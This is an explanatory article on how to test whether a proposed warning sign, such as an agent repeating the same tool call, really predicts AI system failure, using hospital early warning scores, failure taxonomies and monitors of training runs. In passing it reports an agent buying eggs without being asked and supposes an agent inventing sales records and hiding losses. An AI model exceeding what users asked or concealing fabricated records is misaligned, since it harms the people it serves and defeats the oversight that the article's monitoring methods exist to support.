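# How to test whether a claimed warning sign predicts AI system failure

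## What it means for a warning sign to predict failure

A warning sign, or leading indicator, is something people can measure before a failure that supposedly means the failure is more likely. Engineers, consultants and researchers have proposed many such signs for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. One proposal is that an AI agent is about to fail its task if it makes the same tool call three times in a row. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in steps, and a tool call is a step in which it asks other software to do something, such as search a folder or run a test.

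The claim is easy to believe because an agent that searches for the same file name a third time, after finding nothing twice, looks stuck. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of agent errors, treats three repetitions as more than normal human trial and error. OpenHands, a framework for running coding agents, has a component that flags a run when the same action returns the same result four times or an error three times. The component is on by default and can halt the run, according to its documentation page, *Agent Stuck Detector*.

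There are also reasons to doubt that repetition predicts failure. Some of the agents in *MIRAGE-Bench* notice that they have been repeating themselves and try something else. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of agents built on small language models, suggests that an agent can repeat a failed call simply because the call's text stays in the model's input, where the model is prone to copy it. The model's most likely output was an exact copy of the failed call in 19% of cases after the failure, compared with 0% before. One of the software set-ups in the study multiplied exact repeats by 2.6 but left task success unchanged.

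### Classifying, detecting and warning

"Predicts failure" can mean several things. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, separate three tasks that a monitor might perform, and they do so by reference to the onset, the moment the failure begins:

- Classification gives one verdict on a finished run: did it fail or not?
- Detection raises an alarm once the failure is under way.
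- Early warning raises an alarm before the failure starts.

Only an early warning leaves time to stop or redirect the system before the failure begins. The lead time is the time from the first alarm to the start of the failure, and it is negative if the alarm comes after the failure has begun.

The repeated tool call could predict, detect or classify a failure, depending on what counts as the failure and who is looking. Suppose an agent repairing a bug makes three identical calls at step 12 and starts writing a faulty repair at step 40. If the failure is the faulty repair, the sign came 28 steps before it. If the failure is getting stuck in a loop, and the loop began with the first pointless repeat, the third call came after the failure had started, so the sign detected it rather than predicted it. An engineer who searches yesterday's logs for triple calls to find the bad runs is using the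 sign to classify. The OpenHands component is mostly a detector in this sense, since its stated purpose is to prevent infinite loops and wasted resources.

A sign can identify failures almost perfectly and still be useless for warning of them. De Negri and colleagues studied a failure in which a language model repeats the same text until it reaches its length limit. Every response that failed this way reached the limit, so a rule that checked only for reaching the limit classified finished responses almost perfectly. But the rule gave no advance warning, because it fired only at the end of the response. Monitors of the model's internal activity usually fired before the repetition began in two of the three models tested, but usually fired after it began in the third.

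Working out afterwards which step caused a failure is also different from predicting it. *AgentForesight* (2026), which concerns systems of several cooperating agents, contrasts such post-mortems with auditing a run while it unfolds. A post-mortem may help engineers repair the system, but it comes too late for the run that failed. It can also suggest warning signs, but nobody has yet tested them on a run whose outcome was still unknown.

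### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a company records 10,000 runs of an agent, and 100 of them fail. The triple call appears in 80 of the failed runs and in 495 of the 9,900 successful ones. In those 495 runs, the agent repeats itself but still finishes the job.

| | Run failed | Run did not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
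| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of runs that fail, here 1%. Sensitivity is the share of failures that the sign flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy runs that the sign does not flag, here 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%.

When an alarm goes off, an engineer wants to know how likely the run is to fail. That probability is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are followed by a failure. Although the last two figures above look respectable, the PPV is only 80 of 575, or 13.9%, which means about six false alarms for every true one.

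The reason is that healthy runs outnumber failing runs by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces a lot of alarms. The general relation is:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

With the numbers above, the PPV is 0.008 ÷ (0.008 + 0.0495), which again gives 13.9%. If 10% of runs failed instead of 1%, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the PPV would be 64%. So a PPV measured on one system can't be applied to another without knowing how often each fails.

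A PPV of 13.9% can still be useful. In the example, a flagged run is about fourteen times as likely to fail as the average run, while an unflagged run fails only 0.2% of the time. Whether that justifies interrupting 495 healthy runs depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Accuracy, the share of runs classified correctly, is a poor guide here because the triple call is about 94.9% accurate, while a monitor that never raised an alarm would be about 99% accurate.

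Real records can look much less favourable than the invented ones. Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *What Resolve Rate Hides*, searched 2,500 runs of coding agents for fixed patterns of behaviour. One pattern, closely related to the triple call, was the same search query recurring at least twice within ten actions. It appeared in 11.4% of the 685 failed runs and 9.6% of the 1,815 successful ones. The resulting PPV of about 31% is higher than the earlier 13.9%, but 27% of all the runs failed, so seeing a repeated search barely changed the odds of failure. On a harder set of tasks, repeated searches were more common in runs that succeeded.

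A broader pattern, ten or more searches or file reads in a row with no edit or test between them, did somewhat better. It appeared in 56.1% of failed runs and 41.1% of successful ones, for a PPV of about 34%. But it also became more common as tasks got harder, so it may partly reflect task difficulty rather than a problem in the particular run. Shu and colleagues therefore offer their patterns as places to start an inspection, not as failure predictors.

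Many signs are scores rather than yes-or-no flags. An agent might get one point for each repeated call, and someone has to choose how many points set off an alarm. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC) summarizes performance across all the possible choices. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failing case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The triple call in the table, scored as one or zero, has an AUROC of 0.875. It would have the same AUROC at a base rate of 10%, even though a much larger share of its alarms would be correct.

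AUROC also doesn't depend on when the alarm fires, which is how the length-limit rule could score almost perfectly. A high AUROC doesn't show that the sign has detected anything about the run itself, either. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a predictor that used only fixed properties of each task, before the agent had taken any steps, and reached an AUROC of 0.841 on a standard set of software repairs. That is within the range of systems that monitor the agent as it works. Some of those systems may therefore be separating hard tasks from easy ones, which is useful for planning but gives little help in deciding whether to stop a run and retry the same task.

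Calibration, a separate property, is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated monitor gives each of 200 runs a 20% chance of failing, about 40 of them should fail. Halving all of its probabilities would not change its AUROC, because the runs would keep the same ranking, but the monitor would then underestimate the risk by half.

### Early warning scores in hospitals

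Medicine has the closest well-studied parallel. An early warning score is a number that hospital staff calculate, usually from vital signs, to identify patients who are about to deteriorate. *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients* (Gerry, Bonnici and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 95 studies of such scores. The scores most often used breathing rate and heart rate, followed by oxygen saturation, temperature and blood pressure. Researchers most often tried to predict death, and the most common time horizon was 24 hours.

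The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) is a simple example. Its current version, NEWS2, uses six measurements: breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, temperature, and level of consciousness. Staff give each measurement 0 to 3 points depending on how far it is from normal, and add 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen. The total ranges from 0 to 20.

Take an invented patient who is alert and breathing ordinary air. The ranges in the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017) give the following points:

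| Measurement | Reading | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | None | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 105 mmHg | 1 |
| Pulse per minute | 112 | 2 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4 °C | 1 |
| Total | | 7 |

No single reading here is extreme, but the total is high enough to call for an emergency team. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) recommends an urgent review by a clinician for a total of 5 or 6, and an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills for 7 or more. A score of 3 on any one measurement also prompts an urgent review, whatever the total. The thresholds matter as much as the points because they determine who should respond at each level of the score, and how.

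Gerry and colleagues estimate that hospitals use early warning scores hundreds of millions of times a year, because nurses reassess most inpatients every few hours. They judged that hospitals probably use these scores more than any other type of clinical prediction model. NHS England now requires NEWS2 in acute hospitals and ambulance services, according to the systematic review *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*. Despite this wide use, the scores have a poor validation record.

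The arithmetic in the agent example also applies to hospital patients. In *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015) give a base rate of 0.02 deteriorations per patient-day and argue that AUROC (often called the C-statistic in medicine) can mislead for events this rare. At that base rate, a sign with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would have a PPV of about 25%, or about three false alarms for each true one.

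Hospitals can reduce false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, but they then miss more patients. *Early Warning Scores in Emergency Department Patients Aged 80 Years or Older* measured this trade-off for the NEWS2 score. At a threshold where 5% of alarms were correct (a PPV of 5%), NEWS2 identified 71.2% of the patients it was meant to find (its sensitivity). At a threshold with a PPV of 10%, sensitivity fell to 28.1%.

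A sign of AI failure needs, if anything, more checking than a vital sign does. A patient's pulse means roughly the same thing from one hospital to the next, but the meaning of an agent's behaviour may vary much more between systems. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 126 combinations of language model and surrounding software on the same kind of coding task. Runs with fewer errors were more likely to succeed in 47 of the combinations, while runs with more errors were more likely to succeed in 48.

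### Why the question matters for AI now

Warning signs are needed while AI systems are in use, partly because the tests developers run before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "evaluation gap".

The report gives three reasons why test results may not predict failures in use. Many tests do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. For example, a model can reach the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. A system can also do well on tests and still behave badly in use. In one study the report cites, language models that researchers had adjusted to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.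 Finally, no set of tests can cover every use of a general-purpose system, so some failures will first appear after release.

The problem is more pressing for agents. Bengio and colleagues note that because agents act on their own, people have less opportunity to step in before a failure does harm. A reliable warning sign would restore some of that opportunity, but an unreliable one could do harm by halting runs that would have succeeded or by reassuring people whose system is about to fail.

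To check a proposed warning sign, investigators first state the claim exactly and define the failure without reference to the sign. They then turn to past records, where they can weigh lead time against false alarms. If the sign passes, they must fix its threshold and test it on new cases, including when failures are too rare to count. They then test whether acting on the alarm helps, and retest the sign when the model or its use changes.

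## Turning lists of warning signs into claims that can be tested

Most proposed warning signs reach engineers in lists. Consultants and programmers write some of these lists from experience. Researchers produce others, called taxonomies, by reading through many failures and sorting them into named categories. A list can be good in three different ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others:

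- **Description:** the entries match things that really happen.
- **Agreement:** different people who apply the list to the same case give the same answer.
- **Prediction:** cases that show a sign go on to fail more often than cases that don't.

A leading indicator needs all three. Published lists usually manage description, and the better taxonomies also check agreement, but few of them test prediction.

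### Lists drawn from experience

In *7 signs your team is losing control of your AI-built app*, Torgunakova and Turner (2026) describe problems that their software consultancy, Evil Martians, keeps seeing. These problems include slow pages, fixes that break something else, security that everyone assumes someone else is handling, and code changes that nobody understands. Their explanation for slow pages is plausible. Usually one person tests an AI-built app with a few sample records, so an inefficient database search goes unnoticed until users add real data.

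Evil Martians also sells repairs to AI-built apps, so its staff see many apps in trouble but presumably fewer that never needed help. If half of all healthy apps also contain code changes that nobody understands, an owner can learn very little from that sign. Some of the signs, such as slow pages, are already failures.

Other lists have a similar basis. *AI usage generates a fragile codebase* (Merz, 2026) draws on experience at two large technology companies to name four ways AI makes software fragile, including shallow tests and needless complexity. *Spotting and Avoiding ROT in Your Agentic AI* (McCallum, 2026) argues by analogy. ROT stands for "Rogue Operator Threat", the danger that an automated system with broad powers and little oversight does growing damage that nobody notices. McCallum compares such a system to Nick Leeson, the rogue trader who hid losses at Barings Bank for three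 years until losses of £800 million bankrupted it. An AI agent might likewise invent sales records until an audit exposes them.

The analogy is a good reason to look for hidden losses, and McCallum proposes sensible controls, such as requiring human approval for more than 10 orders an hour. But McCallum gives no data on whether agents that place more orders, or show any other measurable sign, later do more damage.

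Experienced people can be wrong about warning signs. In *When an AI Prototype Turns into a Product*, Brodzinski (2026) recalls a forecast, made at the start of a project that relied heavily on AI, that work would go very fast at first and then slow sharply as technical debt (shortcuts that make code harder to change later) built up. Brodzinski reports that the forecast was wrong. One project doesn't refute the general idea, but it shows that a forecast as plausible as most entries on the lists above can fail when checked.

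### Taxonomies coded from failures

Taxonomies rest on more systematic evidence. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure between people and AI agents. One is "boundary violation", in which the agent does more than the user asked. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. The researchers also checked a random sample of 280 database records that their search had passed over and found 23 more relevant incidents. All 23 fitted the existing categories, which is good evidence that the taxonomy describes these failures well.

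In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) collected failures from research papers and from GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs. The size of a category is hard to interpret because it can depend on where the failures were collected. Failures of external tools made up 26.3% of the GitHub records but only 2.8% of those from research papers. The share in any particular company's system may not be close to either figure.

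Li and colleagues also show that a repeated tool call can have more than one cause. They classify the failure as poor self-regulation if the agent ignores an error message and keeps retrying, but as an external tool failure if the agent's request is valid and the outside service is down. A monitor that only counts identical calls can't distinguish these two causes.

A third group of researchers works from transcripts of agent runs. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) read failed runs step by step and marked the first failure from which the agent never recovered. MAST, an earlier taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues, sorts multi-agent system failures into 14 types. When Li and colleagues compared MAST with their own list, 63% of their GitHub records fell into types that MAST lacks, while MAST had finer categories for coordination between agents. Teams that start from different taxonomies,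 even credible ones, could therefore watch for quite different failures.

Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is at chance level, and 1 means it is perfect. The correction for chance matters because raw agreement can make a vague category look reliable. For example, two people who each label 90% of cases "fine" at random will agree 82% of the time.

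| Taxonomy | Cases | Categories | Kappa between people | Successful runs for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 695 incidents | 12 | 0.74–0.93 | None |
| Li and colleagues | 1,593 failure records | 65 | 0.61–0.79 | None |
| Barke and colleagues | 170 failed runs | 9 | 0.89 | None |

Two or three people independently rated the samples behind these figures, the smallest of which, from Barke and colleagues, had 30 runs. The figures also partly reflect work on the definitions. In a pilot, Li and colleagues reached a kappa of only about 0.3 to 0.4, which they attributed largely to ambiguous cases and differing readings of the categories. They rewrote the rules before the final coding.

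### When raters agree on the answer but not the reason

Even when trained researchers agree well on how to apply a category, an AI model may apply it differently, and AI models now do much of this labelling. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, found a large gap when studying "Compositional Collapse", a failure in which a model identifies a necessary part of a problem and then drops or misuses it. The model might write that a rate changes halfway through, then calculate as if the rate had stayed the same.

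Beesetty gave school-level math problems in 11 languages to 12 models and analyzed 2,316 graded answers, of which 1,546 were wrong. The same language model, Claude Sonnet 5, checked each answer for evidence of several kinds of failure. One was "Reasoning Drift", in which the early steps are right but a later error spreads through the rest. A program then gave each wrong answer a single label by checking the categories in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. It checked another category, "Collapse", first, and Collapse was the most common label for all 12 models.

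This result was mostly due to the order in which the categories were checked. In 50.1% of the failures, the inspector had found evidence for more than one category, nearly always Collapse and Drift. When Beesetty checked Drift first, Drift became the most common failure in 11 of the 12 models. Across the six orders that could make a difference, Collapse's share of failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, although the models' answers were the same.

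Beesetty then asked native speakers of all 11 languages to review 179 of the answers. They agreed almost perfectly with the inspector on whether an answer was correct, with a kappa of 0.932. For the 142 answers they judged wrong, they also decided whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it. Here is how their decisions compared with the inspector's:

| | Reviewer: Collapse | Reviewer: not Collapse | Total |
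|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector: Collapse | 38 | 56 | 94 |
| Inspector: not Collapse | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| Total | 52 | 90 | 142 |

The two agreed on 72 of the 142 answers, or 50.7%. Given how often each used the label, they would be expected to agree on 45.7% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.507 − 0.457) ÷ (1 − 0.457), which comes to 0.093 using the unrounded percentages.

People could apply the category fairly consistently, so the kappa was this low because the inspector was applying something else, not because the category was too vague to use. Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language rate the same 142 answers without seeing the earlier ratings. On the 121 answers where both people gave a definite verdict, the kappa between them was 0.659, while neither set of reviewers had a kappa above 0.094 with the inspector.

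The instructions were largely to blame. The reviewers had a short definition, one example and a yes-or-no question. The inspector had a slightly broader definition, no example, and orders to search every answer for evidence of every category, which may have encouraged it to find some. When Beesetty gave the same model the reviewers' instructions word for word, its agreement with the second set of reviewers rose from 0.147 to 0.636, close to the level between the people themselves. (Both figures cover the 106 answers on which the reviewers and the re-instructed model all gave a definite verdict.)

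So the inspector had failed, but a better prompt fixed most of the problem. Seeing this required the second set of human ratings, because the first set alone would have suggested that the category was at fault. Checking the inspector against another AI model would also have been misleading, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro, given the inspector's original prompt, agreed with the inspector at 0.333 and with the human raters at no more than 0.090.

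Tracing the disagreements also uncovered two broken test questions. Their Bengali and Chinese translations omitted the fact that one character's puppies had spots, which changed the correct answer to one of them from 89% to 11%. Models that solved the question as written were therefore marked wrong. Across 32 answers to these two questions, the inspector found Collapse in 27, while the two rounds of reviewers found it in 4 and 8. In these cases, anyone using the inspector's label as a sign of a failing model would have mistaken a translation error for a model failure.

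The study covers only one category and eight basic problem structures, and all the reviewers saw the same example, which may have helped them agree. It also does not show that the repaired label predicts failure, because the reviewers applied it only to answers they had already judged wrong.

### Comparing failures with successes

Suppose an engineer examines only the 100 failed runs from the running example and finds the triple call in 80 of them. The engineer can't tell from these runs alone whether the triple call is a useful warning sign, because that also depends on how often it appears in healthy runs. In the example, it appeared in 5% of healthy runs, which gave a PPV of 13.9%. If it had appeared in 80% of them, it would have flagged 7,920 healthy runs along with the 80 failed ones. Only 1% of its alarms would then have been correct, the same as the base rate, so the sign would have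 been worthless.

A collection of failures can therefore show how many failures a sign catches (its sensitivity), but not its specificity or PPV. Those measures also require cases without failure, which researchers sometimes have but leave out. Barke and colleagues ran an agent on 115 retail tasks and analyzed the 39 runs that failed. The other 76 could have shown how often a successful agent makes the same missteps. Wang and colleagues removed 52 candidate incidents because the agent had caused no actual failure or harm. Both choices suit a study of what goes wrong, but they rule out testing whether a sign predicts failure.

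Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, offer a better pattern. They studied groups of AI agents that debate a question over several rounds before settling on an answer. They built a taxonomy from 3,211 failed debates, then took 500 successful ones for comparison. It turned out that 91.2% of the successful debates also contained at least one error. Some kinds of error were no more common in failures than in successes:

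| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Recovery from mistakes | 37% | 94% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |

The comparison suggests that reasoning errors do not distinguish failed debates from successful ones. Someone who read only the failed debates would find these errors in about a third of them and might well list them as a warning sign. Premature consensus, in which the agents agree before checking the evidence, looks much more promising.

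The large differences warrant caution for two reasons. First, an AI model labelled both sets of debates, but its instructions presupposed a failure in the failed debates and hid the outcome of the successful ones, so it may have looked harder for certain errors in the failed debates. Second, persistent wrong framing is nearly the failure itself, since agents who never abandon a mistaken reading of the question will rarely answer it correctly.

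Pitre and colleagues then tried to predict errors before they happened. They paired 304 debates so that both debates in a pair were on the same question but only one ended in the right answer. An AI model that wasn't given the outcomes marked the round in which each of three errors began. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict, after each round, whether an error would start in the next. It used only the agents' answers and stated confidence, and they tested it only on pairs it hadn't seen in training.

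For premature consensus, the AUROC was 0.75. The model gave advance warning in 69% of the debates where the error occurred, and 60% of its warnings were correct. A simple rule that warned whenever the agents disagreed caught 97% of those debates, but only 45% of its warnings were correct. Since 44% of all the debates contained the error, the rule was little better than warning every time. The model did much better, with an AUROC of 0.96, on another error, in which one agent gives no answer and the group never properly recovers. A rule that warned whenever an agent abstained also did well. It caught more cases than the model (92% against 74%), but a smaller share of its warnings were correct (74% against 88%).

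These models predict errors in the discussion, not wrong final answers. In the 304 paired debates, each of the three errors was about as common in debates that ended correctly as in those that didn't. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier comparison, in which premature consensus was 3.5 times as common in failures. The earlier difference may have come partly from the unequal labelling instructions or from harder questions, both of which the paired design removed. Pitre and colleagues showed that some errors can be predicted one round ahead, but we don't yet know whether avoiding them would produce more correct answers.

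### A sign that reverses with size

A warning sign may be correlated with later failures only under some conditions. In *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026) simulated small, medium and large health organizations, which started with 4, 10 and 22 AI agents. They proposed several indicators for managers to watch, including the share of "orphan" agents, which nobody is responsible for, and the share of agents that have drifted from their approved settings. In simulations where nobody governed the agents, they measured how well these two indicators tracked the next month's incident rate.

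On a scale from −1 to +1, the correlation was about +0.6 for both indicators in the medium organization and a little over +0.4 in the small one. In the large organization it was nearly −0.5, so a rise in orphan agents tended to precede a month with fewer incidents per agent. Prakash and colleagues suggest that incident rates there had reached a ceiling while the number of orphans kept growing.

The simulation shows that a sensible-sounding indicator can point in opposite directions in two organizations that differ mainly in size. A manager who had tested it only in the medium-sized organization would have had no reason to expect this. The results are not evidence about real hospitals, because the researchers chose every probability. The simulation also covered only six months, and two quantities that both rise as an organization adds agents can be correlated without one giving useful warning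 of the other.

### What untested lists are good for

An untested list of warning signs can still be useful. It gives people shared names for problems that look alike but need different repairs. An engineer who can tell an agent that ignores errors from a service that is down will know whether to change the agent's retry limit or its connection to the service. Lists are also the main source of hypotheses. People are unlikely to think of testing the triple call until they have noticed it in failed runs, and some hospital early warning scores also began as a consensus among clinicians.

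Lists also make good checklists for review, because many entries are worth acting on whether or not they predict anything. If nobody is responsible for an app's security, the owner should find someone, even without a study of later break-ins. Pitre and colleagues recommend a similarly modest use for their taxonomy, as structured evidence for analysis and debugging.

This defence covers actions that take little time or money and are useful in themselves. It doesn't cover stopping a run automatically, waking an engineer at night, or telling a customer that a system is safe because it shows none of the seven signs. Justifying the first two requires knowing how many alarms are false, and justifying the third requires knowing how many failures occur without any of the signs, but a list drawn from experience includes neither number.

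### A template for a testable claim

Anyone who wants to turn a listed warning sign into a claim that could prove false has to specify six things. The table specifies them for the repeated tool call and for fixes that break something else, which is one of the signs that Torgunakova and Turner describe. All the details in the table are invented.

| Part of the claim | Repeated tool call | Fixes that break something else |
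|---|---|---|
| Sign: what to measure | Consecutive calls to the same tool with the same input | Share of bug fixes that someone has to undo or correct within a week |
| Threshold: how much of it raises an alarm | Three in a row | More than 20% in a month |
| Failure: what the sign should predict | The agent submits a repair that fails the project's tests | Users can't reach the app for an hour or more |
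| Period: how long to wait for the failure | From the third call to the end of the run | The next three months |
| Population: which cases the claim covers | Bug repairs by one version of the agent on the company's own code | AI-built apps with paying customers |
| Comparison: which cases should fail less often | Runs on similar tasks that reach the same step without a triple call | Similar apps that stay at or below 20% |

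The first claim is that when this agent repairs bugs in the company's code, a run with three identical tool calls in a row is more likely to end in a faulty repair than a run that got equally far on a similar task without them.

Filling in the template requires decisions that a list can leave vague. For example, an agent that checks every minute whether another program has finished will make identical calls for a good reason. The engineer must decide whether to count those calls before looking at which runs failed, because afterward it is tempting to exclude whatever turned out to be a false alarm. The failure also needs its own definition, including the moment it begins (its onset). Otherwise, the sign may be counted as part of the failure it is supposed to predict.

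The comparison is the easiest part to get wrong. The triple call could seem to predict failure when it only separates hard tasks from easy ones, as some other predictors may. Hard tasks tend to produce long runs, which give more chances to repeat a call. Comparing runs on similar tasks at the same step reduces this problem.

Finally, the claim should say how much more likely failure is after the warning sign, or almost any difference will count as success. The engineer might require that at least 10% of flagged runs fail, and that flagged runs fail at least five times as often as the comparison runs. The invented records from the previous section meet the first requirement, with a PPV of 13.9%. We can't check the second because the records don't include how hard each task was or how far each run had got when the alarm went off.

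## Defining the failure and when it began

Investigators can make the same warning sign look better or worse just by changing the definition of the failure. Hospital predictions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, show how large the effect can be. Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, supplies a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version of the model during 198,494 hospital visits without showing its scores to staff. They then checked the same scores against three standard definitions:

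| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Median time from arrival to onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 4.1 hours |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 | 5.8 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 1.7 hours |

It isn't clear which definition suits the model best. The AUROC was highest under SEP-1, but at any given threshold a larger share of alarms was correct under Sepsis-3, which labels more than twice as many visits septic.

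The result also depends on what counts as one case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the same version of the model in 31,951 hospital stays. Using each patient's highest score before sepsis gave an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%, while treating every prediction as a separate case gave 0.62 and 4%. The higher figures describe how well the model picks out patients over a whole stay, but the lower ones are closer to what a nurse needs to know when looking at a single score.

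A test also has to specify how long after an alarm a failure still counts. If that period is long enough, almost any alarm will turn out to be correct. At the base rate of 0.02 deteriorations per patient-day from Romero-Brufau and colleagues, and if each day's risk is independent, random alarms would be right 2% of the time when the deterioration had to come within a day, but about 13% of the time when it could come within a week. The period should therefore match the time in which someone could use the warning.

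Investigators have to make these choices before they look at any results. Even then, the outcome records can mislead if the warning sign itself, a poor way of measuring time or people's reactions affect what gets recorded, or if some failures go unnoticed.

### Signs that help define the failure

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested whether monitors could predict imminent failures in language model training. They found 358 public training runs whose logs showed a failure. In some, the model's reward collapsed. In others, the training error jumped and never recovered, or the log filled with invalid numbers. Others had a sharp rise in KL divergence, which measures how far training has moved the model from a reference version.

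Zhao and colleagues drew 100 failures from those with suitable logs and matched each with two healthy runs from the same source. Each monitor checked a run at up to four checkpoints, using only what had been logged by then, and could raise one alarm. For a fair comparison, the researchers set every monitor's threshold to allow one false alarm per five healthy runs. They set the thresholds using runs from other sources to avoid tuning them to the test runs.

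At that rate, the best monitor in the main comparison caught 41 of the 100 failures (95% confidence interval 32 to 51). This monitor was a statistical model that combined many simple rules about the shape of the curves. Large language models, which could also read a description of the experiment and its code, caught between 22 and 36. A rule that flagged sudden spikes in the training error caught 17.

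A simple threshold on KL divergence did better than all of these monitors, catching 51 failures. Zhao and colleagues left it out of the comparison because 38 of the 100 failures had been labelled using a KL criterion.

The KL rule used only values from before the failure. But a rising quantity passes a low threshold before a high one, so for those 38 runs, the test shows little more than that KL divergence tends to rise before it gets very high. If the rule caught all 38, for example, it caught only 13 of the other 62 failures, or 21%. Testing whether KL divergence predicts failure in general would require scoring it on failures identified by another measurement.

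The triple call has the same problem if "stuck in a loop" counts as the failure, because an engineer would recognize a loop by its repeated calls.

People who label failures by hand can introduce the same error. An engineer who knows that an alarm went off may look harder for a failure, or may count a doubtful case as one. Checking only the flagged runs has a similar effect. If both flagged and unflagged runs contain unnoticed failures, the engineer will find only those in the flagged runs, and the sign will look more predictive than it is.

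*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for reviewers who judge when a patient's condition began to depart from its expected course. The reviewers see only the records that existed at the time, without the model's output, the later treatment or the final outcome. The cases they review include both patients who later had complications and patients who didn't. To guard against hindsight, the organizers can reveal the records in order and lock each judgment before showing the next record. They also have a second person reassess a sample chosen in advance, which must not consist only of disputed cases or alarms.

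### Lead time created by the clock

A timing error can make a warning sign appear to give lead time that nobody could have used. Sánchez Andreu (2026) found such an error in an earlier version of *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems* and withdrew that version's claims of early warning.

The earlier version analyzed vibrations from 17 machine bearings that had run until they failed. The detector learned each bearing's normal vibration from an early part of its life, then raised an alarm when the vibration changed enough. It seemed to work very well, with a median lead time of 190 minutes.

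However, the period of "normal" vibration ended at 20% of each bearing's total lifetime, which nobody can know until the bearing has failed. The detector gave its first warning almost as soon as it could, within a minute of that point for 15 of the 17 bearings and within five minutes for the other two. A bearing that lasted 100 minutes would therefore get about 80 minutes of warning, and one that lasted 500 minutes would get about 400. The rank correlation between lead time and lifetime was exactly 1, so a longer-lived bearing always had a longer lead time.

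Sánchez Andreu then repeated the test on nine of the bearings, using a normal period of fixed length. A detection counted as a success only if there was no false alarm early on. The detector succeeded for six bearings, with a median lead time of 1.5 minutes. The same kind of detector, using a combination of ten standard vibration measurements, succeeded for all nine, with a median lead time of 74 minutes.

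The 190-minute and 1.5-minute figures are not directly comparable, because the second covers only the six successes. The dataset also has no independent record of when the physical damage began, so even the 74 minutes may include time after the fault had started.

An engineer could easily make the same mistake with an AI agent by treating the first 20% of its steps as normal behaviour, because the number of steps is unknown until the run ends. Zhao and colleagues also measured time as a share of each training run, but they used the planned length, which the developers had set at the start, so a live monitor could have used the same measure.

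Healthy runs have no onset, but they still need a reference time. Otherwise a monitor could separate failing runs from healthy ones based only on how far along each run is. In a second test, Zhao and colleagues controlled for this by giving the monitors the same stretch of training from each failed run and its healthy partner. The best AUROC was 0.74 when the stretch ended 2% of the run's planned length before the failure, and 0.67 when it ended 10% before.

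Some failures have no sharp beginning, so a single onset time would be falsely precise. Yang and colleagues recommend an interval that runs from the last check at which reviewers saw no problem to the first at which they saw one. Suppose reviewers judge that an agent was on track at step 30 and off track at step 40. An alarm at step 25 came before the onset and an alarm at step 45 came after it, but an alarm at step 35 could have come before or after.

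### Signs that follow people's reactions

An alarm can come hours before the official start of a failure and still tell people nothing new, because someone has already noticed the problem. Yang and colleagues make this precise by splitting the lead time in two:

lead over the event = lead over human recognition + delay from recognition to the event

Suppose a doctor suspects an infection and orders a blood test at 09:00. The model raises its alarm at 10:00, and the patient meets the official criteria for sepsis at 15:00. The alarm comes five hours before the official onset, but one hour after the doctor ordered the test. The model has a five-hour lead only because the official onset is six hours later than the doctor's suspicion.

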